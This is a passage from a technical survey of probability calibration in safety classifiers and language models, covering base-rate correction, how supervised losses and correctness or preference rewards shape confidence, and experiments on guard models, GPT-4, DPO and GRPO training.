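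### Correcting for a changed base rate

One kind of population shift has an exact correction that needs no new scored examples. Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message with score s breaks a rule are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket measures how much more common the score is among violations than among harmless messages. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the score. Now suppose the base rate changes but cases within each class look the same as before. The first bracket stays fixed and only the prior odds change, so

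new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

In the earlier example, a classifier moved from a balanced test set to a forum where 5% of messages break a rule, which lowers the prior odds of a violation from 1 to 1/19. A calibrated probability of 0.90, which is odds of 9, therefore becomes odds of 9/19. That is a probability of 9/28, or about 0.32, so "allowed" is now the more likely label.

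In log odds, the correction adds log(1/19) = −2.94 to every score, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a known intercept. It requires only one new quantity, the forum's base rate, which moderators can estimate by labelling a random sample. If they find 20 violations in 400 messages, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which would correct a score of 0.90 to between 0.22 and 0.40.

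The correction works only on probabilities that were calibrated at the old base rate. Suppose a model returns 0.99 for "breaks a rule" on the balanced test set, but the true rate at that score is 87%, as with R's confidences. Applying the formula to the raw 0.99 gives 0.84 on the new forum. Applying temperature scaling before the formula gives 0.26.

The assumption that each class looks the same on the new forum as in the test set may be wrong for content moderation. If most violations on the new forum are coded insults that the model doesn't recognise, violations will receive lower scores than they did in the test set, and the formula will understate the risk of low-scoring messages. A Platt fit to the corrected probabilities of a few hundred labelled messages from the new forum can check this. If the slope is far from 1 or the intercept is far from 0, more than the class mix has changed.

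### Thresholds at low false-positive rates

A large forum may be able to tolerate wrongly removing only 1% of its harmless messages. The useful measure is then the number of violations a model catches at that false-positive rate. Recalibration with a strictly increasing function can't change that number, because it leaves the messages in the same order.

Scores bunched at 0 and 1 work badly here. For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 messages break a rule, a model might give a score of 1.00 to 4,500 of the violations and to 7,600 of the 95,000 harmless messages. Removing every message that scores 1.00 catches 90% of violations, but the false-positive rate is 8%, and the forum can't reduce it by raising the threshold. The forum could reach 1% by removing one in eight of the tied messages at random, but it would then catch only 11% of violations.

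*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports almost this pattern in a guard that reasons about text and images before giving a verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of violations it catches). A guard trained on labels alone had an ECE of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The two guards had different underlying models and training objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning or of reinforcement learning.

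*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets with its thinking on and off. At a 1% false-positive rate, average recall was 16.8% with thinking and 30.6% without. The weights were identical, so a difference in training can't explain the drop. For a Llama-3-8B safety classifier that the researchers fine-tuned, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without, even though reasoning raised accuracy.

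Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence did not solve the problem. With thinking, recall averaged 15.5% and was zero on four of the nine datasets. Without thinking, it averaged 10.0% and was zero on five. The model stated only a few round numbers, which probably left no threshold strict enough.

Reasoning sometimes improves recall at strict thresholds. When QwQ-32B checked answers about COVID-19 against source texts, it caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with thinking and 26.6% without, at a 1% false-positive rate. Thinking already produced few false alarms on that dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, and across the other datasets of this kind, averaging roughly matched or beat the better mode. It requires a second pass through the model, which takes little compute compared with the reasoning.

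Averaging several reasoning traces could also break ties, but only if the traces disagree. When Na resampled the text-and-image guard's reasoning, the verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases, so most of its ties would remain.

Comparing two models at a 1% false-positive rate also requires many harmless test cases. With only 500, the threshold depends on the five that score highest, so one labelling mistake among those five can move it noticeably.

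## Why supervised losses and correctness rewards lead to different probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can lead a model to different probabilities even when they use the same messages and labels. To see why, suppose the model cannot tell apart the messages in a group, where a share p = 0.7 break a rule (label 1) and the rest are harmless (label 0). Let q be the probability the model gives to label 1 on these messages. The model is calibrated on this group if q = 0.7.

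### The best probability under cross-entropy

SFT minimises cross-entropy, which for a one-token label is the average log score. Over the group, it is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The derivative is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The loss is 0.61 there, 0.76 at q = 0.9, and 1.39 at q = 0.99. During training, each message with label 1 pushes the log odds up in proportion to 1 − q, and each message with label 0 pushes them down in proportion to q. At q = 0.9 the average push is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.20, so training corrects the overconfidence.

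Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether real language models behave this way when the true probabilities are known, in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They prompted 12 models for one random number from a named distribution and trained them with ordinary cross-entropy on answers drawn from it. The test distributions included types absent from training, one of them a two-outcome case like ours. The mismatch between the models' samples and the requested distribution fell by a median factor of two to four. The experiment confirms that a model can learn a whole distribution from single sampled answers, although randomness stated in a prompt is easier to match than uncertainty about a message.

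### The best probability under a correctness reward

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a label and earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It picks label 1 with probability q and is then right 70% of the time. It picks label 0 with probability 1 − q and is then right 30% of the time. The expected reward is

J(q) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is linear in q, so it is highest at either q = 0 or q = 1. The calibrated model gets an expected reward of 0.58, while a model that always answers "breaks a rule" gets 0.70. If only 51% of the messages broke a rule, the best q would still be 1. The expected reward equals one minus the expected absolute error |q − y|, which is an improper scoring rule, as shown in the first section.

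Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the same argument for whole responses. Expected correctness is linear in the response probabilities, so putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal. They also state that every optimum has this form, but this is true only if a single response is best. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward. In our example one label is better than the other, so q = 1 is the only optimum.

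Sampling pushes the probability towards 1. If the developer graded only the most probable label, the average reward would be 0.70 for any q above 0.5, so training would not favour 0.99 over 0.70. With sampling, the less likely label sometimes comes up and is wrong more often than the other one, so training makes it rarer. A wrong label gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes this point about RLVR in general: the reward does not depend on confidence, so it does not specifically discourage confident errors.

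According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), practical algorithms add steps such as limiting the size of each update and normalising rewards within a group of samples, but binary correctness remains their shared signal. In our example, normalisation strengthens the push near certainty. Without it, the average push on the log odds is 0.4 × q(1 − q), which is 0.004 at q = 0.99. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. With large groups, this changes the push to 0.4 × √(q(1 − q)), or 0.04 at the same q.

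A correctness reward also favours guessing over admitting doubt. If "I don't know" earns a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, any label with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks score answers this way and so encourage developers to build models that guess.

### Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model

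The penalty that many developers use to limit this drift is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With q₀ for the starting probability of label 1, the objective becomes

J(q) = 0.3 + 0.4q − β × [q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

Write logit q for the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.4 − β × (logit q − logit q₀) = 0

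or, for any p,

logit q* = logit q₀ + (2p − 1)/β

With the penalty, the optimal probability moves toward 1 but does not reach it. Starting from a calibrated 0.7, the optimum is 0.78 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 0.1. Dymetman gives the general formula, in which the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to control theory of the 2000s and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, as Dymetman notes, and the optimum is then 1 again.

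If the starting model is calibrated, so that q₀ = p for every group of messages, the optimum can be calculated for each one:

| Starting probability | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 |

The messages stay in the same order, because logit p and (2p − 1)/β both rise with p, so recalibration could in principle undo the change in probabilities. Isotonic regression, for example, could map 0.992 back to 0.70. Temperature scaling could undo the change only approximately. With β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.7 restores the 0.70 but gives 0.93 for a message that started at 0.99. The shift in log odds can never exceed 1/β, so it is smaller relative to the original log odds for messages that were already near certain.

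This is no longer possible once finite precision rounds different scores to the same value. An interface that rounds to two decimals would return 1.00 for both of the last two rows at β = 0.1. So would bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, because it rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. With β = 0.01, even the 0.70 case is within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, which 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish from 1. The logits stay distinct for longer than the probabilities do.

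Reinforcement learning can also correct a starting model's ranking. Suppose group A breaks a rule 90% of the time and group B 70% of the time, but the starting model assigns violation probabilities of 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B. With β = 0.1, the optimal log odds are 8.4 for A and 5.4 for B, so A now correctly ranks higher. Discrimination has improved, but both probabilities are above 0.99, so calibration across the two groups combined has become worse.

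### What the derivation leaves out

The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. GRPO's updates also become rare as the model approaches certainty. If all the samples for a message earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the update is zero. With eight samples per message and q = 0.99, this happens about 92% of the time. A trained model may therefore end up anywhere between its starting probability and the calculated optimum.

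The derivation also treats each group of messages as having its own adjustable q. A real network uses the same weights for all messages, so training on easy messages can raise confidence on similar ones where less confidence is warranted. Ma and colleagues argue that a model with very large logits on its training inputs will also assign probabilities near 0 or 1 on nearby inputs, even where the right answer is different.

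When a model reasons before answering, the reward depends on the label at the end of the trace, and the q in the formula becomes the label's probability averaged over all traces. Training makes more traces end in the label that is more often right. But better reasoning can also provide information that the model didn't have when it answered immediately. If a trace can separate the 70% of messages that break a rule from the 30% that don't, probabilities near 0 and 1 are correct. A rise in confidence during training therefore doesn't prove miscalibration without a comparison to accuracy.

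Many different traces can lead to the right label, and any mixture of them earns the same correctness reward. In theory, a weak KL penalty would preserve the starting model's mixture of correct responses. Dymetman argues that this fails in practice because a network cannot represent that ideal distribution exactly. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution stays close to the ideal and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is correct 98% of the time. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small enough, the second has the better objective value despite losing most of the variety. In a classifier, this loss of variety could make more traces agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the message, which would make vote frequency less informative.

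### Rewards for preferred answers

In RLHF the reward comes from a model of what raters prefer, so the probabilities shift towards favoured responses, which may or may not be the correct ones. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain:

P(raters prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

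Developers fit the reward model with cross-entropy on human comparisons, so it may well predict raters' choices with calibrated probabilities. The language model then learns to maximise the reward, and this step can lose the calibration. In Xiao and colleagues' example, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the first response.

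If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the optimum with a KL penalty is

logit q* = logit q₀ + 0.85/β

A model that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.70 with β = 1 but at 0.9998 with β = 0.1. A model that starts at 0.70, already matching the raters, ends at 0.84 with β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, so that the optimal model's probabilities match the share of raters who prefer each response. DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model, because it also trains towards the KL-penalised optimum.

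A model that matches raters' preferences could still be miscalibrated. Suppose raters prefer replies that flag a borderline message, because flagging seems careful, although only 30% of such messages break a rule. A correctness reward would push the probability of "breaks a rule" towards 0, while the preference reward would push it towards 1. If raters favoured flagging by the same margin on every message, all the log odds would shift equally, and the intercept in Platt scaling could remove the shift. But the reward also covers the rest of the reply, so if it depends on tone or length, the shift will vary between messages for reasons unrelated to the label, and no function of the score can correct that.

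### When minimising a proper loss gives calibrated probabilities

The cross-entropy derivation shows that the true probability minimises the loss. A network never finds the true probability of every message, but it can be calibrated without doing so. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss.

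Suppose that 70% of the messages scored at 0.80 break a rule. Replacing 0.80 with 0.70 would lower the expected log score on those messages by 0.028, so such corrections can still improve the model. Conversely, if the model is calibrated, each output is already the best available value for the messages that receive it.

Networks can't apply arbitrary corrections, so Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to smooth ones. The square of a model's "smooth calibration error", a measure that doesn't use bins, is at most the largest reduction in squared loss that a smooth correction could achieve. If no such correction would lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, without proof, that smooth corrections will barely lower the loss of a large network trained on enough data, since a few extra layers could represent the correction and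 training would already have found it.

Simpler models can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In one example, harmless cases lie evenly between −3 and 1 on a single feature, and positive cases lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, which rises steadily through that range. Its best fit predicts about 0.8 just below 1, where only half of the cases are positive. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

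Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to language models that answer in free text, where the correction has to apply to all the ways of phrasing an answer. The model must also be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. This prediction is easy when the answer is one label token and hard when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning. To test the idea, they trained small add-ons to predict the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Base models that answer directly were well calibrated even with under a billion parameters.

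The theory covers pretraining and SFT because both minimise cross-entropy. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining leaves little miscalibration of a simple kind, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. They add that a model can pass their test without having learned anything from its data, for instance by giving every possible text the same probability.

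### Too many passes through the data

These results all concern the loss on new cases, whereas training lowers the loss on the training cases. The two losses are nearly the same when a model sees a huge dataset once, as in most pretraining. They can differ more when a developer fine-tunes a model for many epochs (passes through the data) on a few thousand examples.

Suppose the model memorises each of the 70/30 messages by some irrelevant detail, such as the author's name. It can give probabilities near 1 to the training messages that break a rule and near 0 to the rest, so the training loss approaches zero. These details don't help it classify new messages. If it labels 70% of the new messages "breaks a rule", regardless of whether they do, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, with confidence near 1. Supervised training has then produced probabilities as extreme as those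 from a correctness reward, but with lower accuracy.

Guo and colleagues observed a milder form of this in image classifiers in 2017. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one 110-layer network, the log score on test images worsened late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy would pick the overconfident one. On the same 100-category image set, a standard 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the small, old network. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%, so most of its miscalibration came from logits that were too large by a common factor.

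Language models can show the same drift. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied six factors during fine-tuning, including the number of examples, training steps and model size. The models' confidence kept rising throughout training, whether their predictions were right or wrong.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* examined how individual scores change during SFT in six models, from BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Of the mixed changes in ranking described earlier, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant.

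From one epoch to the next, the average log probability of the models' outputs rose on 51% to 68% of test cases, depending on the model and task. This upward drift was slight in most combinations, and it often came without any improvement in the answer. On the mathematics problems, this is partly an artefact, because an answer that was already right can't improve. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension. Between the first epoch and the end of training, its confidence rose while the answer got worse in 51% of cases, and fell while the answer improved in 12%. Scores based on agreement between repeated outputs tended to be underconfident instead.

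These ranking results don't show whether SFT raises or lowers ECE, and in Xie and colleagues' experiment SFT greatly improved it. But the drift in confidence is a reason to track the log score on held-out cases and stop training when that score begins to worsen, even if accuracy is still improving.

Label smoothing also protects against memorised certainty. It replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. This introduces a small bias, which in our example moves the optimum from 0.70 to 0.68. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that image classifiers trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE before recalibration, but it recommends training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

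### Narrow data and changed conditions

A model that minimises the loss perfectly is still calibrated only on the distribution it was trained on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration error rose for every image classifier tested when the test images came from a different distribution, even after temperature scaling.

Guard models are a useful test of supervised training because they learn from labelled examples and then classify very different traffic. None of the nine guards that Liu and colleagues tested was well calibrated on average. The lowest ECE was 14.4% on user prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on model responses, for MD-Judge. On one large set of prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence between 90% and 100%.

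These figures don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the study did not test the same models before they were trained as guards. Some of the error may also come from differences in safety policy between the benchmarks, which could help explain why WildGuard's ECE is 6.3% on HarmBench's harmful requests but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data.

Other results indicate that the guards learned shortcuts. Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the whole prompt was a single space, but only 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe", which is harmless on its own. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama-Guard was trained on responses from Llama models, and its ECE was 10.5% on responses written by Llama 2 but 49.4% on those written by Solar, a different model. Llama-Guard3 did not follow this pattern, as its ECE was higher on Llama 2's responses (27.4%) than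 on Qwen's (17.1%). The sets of responses from each model were small.

Shift doesn't always cause overconfidence. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still be unreliable. With that F1 score, WildGuard mislabelled at most 13.4% of the prompts. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels, so if both figures are right, at least 21 points of the ECE came from underconfidence.

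Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on one prompt dataset and applied it to the others, but this did little to fix these problems. Average ECE on prompts fell by only 2.2 percentage points for Llama-Guard and 0.4 points for WildGuard, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose by 3.1 points.

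## What experiments found after preference and correctness training

In theory, rewarding preferred or correct answers pushes a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. Experiments on preference training mostly support this. The evidence on correctness rewards is harder to interpret, because several of the main experiments began with models that were already overconfident.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

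The best-known evidence comes from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. It read the model's probability for each of the letters A to D, grouped the probabilities by size, and plotted how often the letters in each group were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

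The plots pool all four options, so the gap for the chosen answer is probably larger than the pooled figure of 0.074. For example, if a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99 and is right 86% of the time, the gap for that option is 0.13. The probabilities of the other three options are then too low by a total of 0.13, so the average gap over all four options is 0.26/4, or 0.065.

A change in accuracy is an unlikely explanation, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. But the plots don't show how much of the loss of calibration came from RLHF. The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, but there is no plot for a model that had only been through SFT, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training method. The rewards also came partly from rules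 about refusing harmful requests, which have little to do with exam questions. The plots also cover only one way of measuring the model's confidence, and Tian and colleagues found later that year that GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from its sampled answers.

### Confidence in the answer and in its format

He and colleagues made the same before-and-after comparison on open Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, testing pretrained and chat versions on seven tasks, including toxic comment detection. Every chat version had a higher ECE than its pretrained counterpart. In the largest models, the accuracy gap between the two versions narrowed or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

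They explain this by distinguishing uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to phrase it. Ideally, training a model to answer multiple-choice questions directly would remove only its uncertainty about the format, as five worked examples in the prompt roughly did for pretrained models. Chat training changed both kinds of uncertainty, and worked examples could not undo the change.

In the 7-billion-parameter models, confidence rose at every stage of chat training, whether or not accuracy did. SFT was one of those stages, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the increase. This is consistent with the theory of cross-entropy, which predicts calibration only on the kind of data the model trained on. General instruction data, which consists mostly of single, assured replies to requests, is very different from a set of messages labelled "breaks a rule" or "allowed".

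The chat format may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages more cleanly by comparing the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. They measured confidence by repeated sampling. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Most of the damage to calibration therefore came from the preference stage, at least in this family of models.

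### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

In RLHF, a language model can pick up a bias from the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for such a bias in how reward models treat stated confidence. They first asked four models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had been trained with SFT only, and the other two were versions of these trained further with PPO or DPO. The SFT-only models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high ones.

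The researchers then took about 3,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and attached random confidence ratings to them, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows how often two models preferred the response named in each row. ArmoRM is a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO is a language model whose probabilities imply a reward.

| Response preferred | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
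| Worse response, no ratings attached | 8% | 25% |
| Worse response, rated high, over the better one, rated low | 59% | 36% |
| Better response rated high, over the same response rated low | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response rated high, over the same response rated low | 87% | 59% |

It is reasonable to reward high confidence in a good response, but a worse response should earn a higher reward when it expresses doubt. The last row shows where the models fail to do this, severely in ArmoRM and mildly in Tulu-2-DPO.

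It is less clear that this bias caused the overconfidence. In the paper's training runs, the standard PPO model learned from prompts that did not ask for a confidence rating, so a preference for high ratings probably had little direct effect on it. The reward model may also favour assured wording in general, but the experiment did not test this because it varied only the ratings.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high ratings on better responses and low ratings on worse ones. The other removes the rating before scoring the response, then adjusts the score. With r for the score, r̄ for a running average of past scores, and s for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

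r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

If a response scores 1 above the average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For a response that scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

Both remedies lowered ECE relative to standard PPO on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B across six datasets. The first reduced Llama3-8B's ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which may account for some of the reduction. Neither remedy rewards a model for stating 0.7 when its chance of being right is 70%. The second remedy's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so when a response's expected score is above average, stating 1 maximizes the reward.

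### Restoring calibration after preference training

If preference training damages calibration, developers may be able to repair it afterwards. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and other subjects. The main version of their method is ordinary SFT on the letter of the correct answer. The table shows ECE on 2,000 further questions from the same sources.

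| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Further SFT | Accuracy, before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

The improvement in calibration after SFT largely held on a different set of science questions, where ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07. So either preference training had not destroyed the information needed for calibrated probabilities, or a few thousand labelled questions were enough to restore it.

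The table is a poor guide to how often preference training harms calibration, because the researchers chose badly calibrated models. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B after finding its calibration decent. They also describe Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it by SFT on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The other three models were trained with DPO, so none of the four is a clear case of reinforcement learning.

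Xiao and colleagues also propose a theory of when such a repair is possible. It defines a threshold, which is the highest accuracy a given architecture can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it must have some calibration error. When the researchers trained the models harder, on the text of the questions as well as the answers, Llama-3.1-Tulu's accuracy rose to 83.4%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty on calibration error. They interpret this as evidence that the model had passed the threshold.

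However, nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real network. The threshold also can't be an absolute barrier for top-label ECE, because a model of any accuracy can reach zero ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The usual explanation, overfitting, also fits the result, since Llama-3.1-Tulu's accuracy rose by 21 points on questions like those it had trained on but by less than 2 points on the separate science questions.

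In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same model by converting the activations at each layer into probabilities for the answer letters. When both versions chose the same answer, their probabilities were similar through most of the layers, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

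Dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, should largely undo the first pattern, and in this study it did. With the temperature fitted to labelled questions, ECE fell from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Temperature scaling left much larger errors in the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested, so the damage to calibration probably differs between models.

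### Correctness rewards on commonsense and moderation

The most relevant study of correctness rewards for classification is by Yaldiz and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in two ways. With SFT, each model learned to give the correct label immediately. With GRPO, each model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning before giving a label, and was rewarded for correct labels, with no KL penalty.

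The researchers trained each model on either 500 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation data, labelled "Safe" or "Unsafe". They tested the models on the remaining cases and on a second dataset for each task. OpenBookQA has four-option science questions, and XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. Confidence was the probability of the decision token. Each cell below gives accuracy and then ECE, both in per cent.

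| Test set | Model | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.49 / 29.91 | 68.55 / 7.36 | 73.67 / 24.39 |
| | 4B | 76.97 / 20.96 | 79.12 / 8.81 | 81.84 / 16.98 |
| | 8B | 80.51 / 16.78 | 81.33 / 5.96 | 83.78 / 14.80 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.80 / 18.97 | 79.20 / 4.60 | 86.17 / 11.52 |
| | 4B | 88.40 / 10.67 | 89.80 / 4.76 | 92.79 / 6.74 |
| | 8B | 91.60 / 7.22 | 91.80 / 4.29 | 94.39 / 4.88 |
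| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.20 / 16.17 | 83.73 / 3.52 | 87.80 / 12.20 |
| | 4B | 74.07 / 24.29 | 87.54 / 5.26 | 88.98 / 11.00 |
| | 8B | 81.78 / 17.33 | 88.08 / 3.91 | 88.81 / 10.68 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.89 / 22.97 | 76.00 / 11.93 | 79.78 / 20.22 |
| | 4B | 80.89 / 18.18 | 86.22 / 8.26 | 87.78 / 12.21 |
| | 8B | 83.56 / 15.45 | 86.78 / 6.84 | 86.22 / 13.54 |

GRPO was more accurate than SFT in 11 of the 12 rows, by about 3 points on average. SFT had the lower ECE in all 12 rows, including the ones for datasets the models had not trained on.

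After GRPO, the smallest model's ECE on OpenAI's moderation data was 12.20%, the same as its error rate (100% − 87.80% accuracy), so nearly every label must have had a confidence close to 1. If moderators reviewed only labels below a confidence threshold, they would see none of such a model's mistakes.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much GRPO changed the models' confidence. For a model that is overconfident throughout, mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, the starting models' mean confidence was between 97% and 99% in every row. GRPO raised it in 11 of the 12 rows, by at most about 2 percentage points. ECE fell in every row because accuracy rose.

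### Why the decision token was nearly always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues then asked why GRPO had not found better-calibrated ways to answer. They sampled 64 reasoning traces per question from the starting models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the traces, depending on the model and dataset, ended in a decision token with a probability above 0.99. They concluded that reinforcement learning had no calibrated traces to reinforce.

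To find out what the decision token depends on, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a different prompt and had it choose a label again. If the model had labelled a prompt "Safe", for example, they gave it a trace that ended in "Unsafe". The model switched to the label that the new reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, and usually gave that label a probability close to 1.

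The swapped reasoning was about a different prompt, so a model that checked it against the actual prompt should have been less certain. The near-certainty is strong evidence that the decision token copies the conclusion of the reasoning. The token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label, which can be very different from the chance that the label is right.

The conclusion about missing traces is weaker. A correctness reward depends only on whether the label is right, so it would not have favoured traces ending with a probability of 0.70 even if some had existed. A shortage of such traces is therefore not needed to explain the result.

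A model's uncertainty can also appear as disagreement between its traces, which vote frequency would measure. Yaldiz and colleagues had the samples to calculate vote frequency for the starting models but did not report it. Their study therefore does not show whether the starting models' votes were well calibrated or whether GRPO made their calibration worse.

### A loss for the decision token

Because the confidence scores came from the decision token, Yaldiz and colleagues changed how that token is trained. They applied the GRPO reward only to the reasoning and trained the decision token with a cross-entropy loss weighted at 0.001. If the sampled label is correct, the target is a probability of 1 for that label. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every label, which is 0.5 each for "Safe" and "Unsafe". They chose equal targets because pushing a wrong label's probability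 any lower could make the model output a label that contradicts its own reasoning.

With two labels, this loss resembles SFT more than it may seem to. Suppose that traces of a certain kind point to "Unsafe" and are right 80% of the time, and let q be the probability of the "Unsafe" token after them. The training samples labels at temperature 1, so "Unsafe" comes up with probability q and "Safe" with probability 1 − q. The average target for "Unsafe" is then

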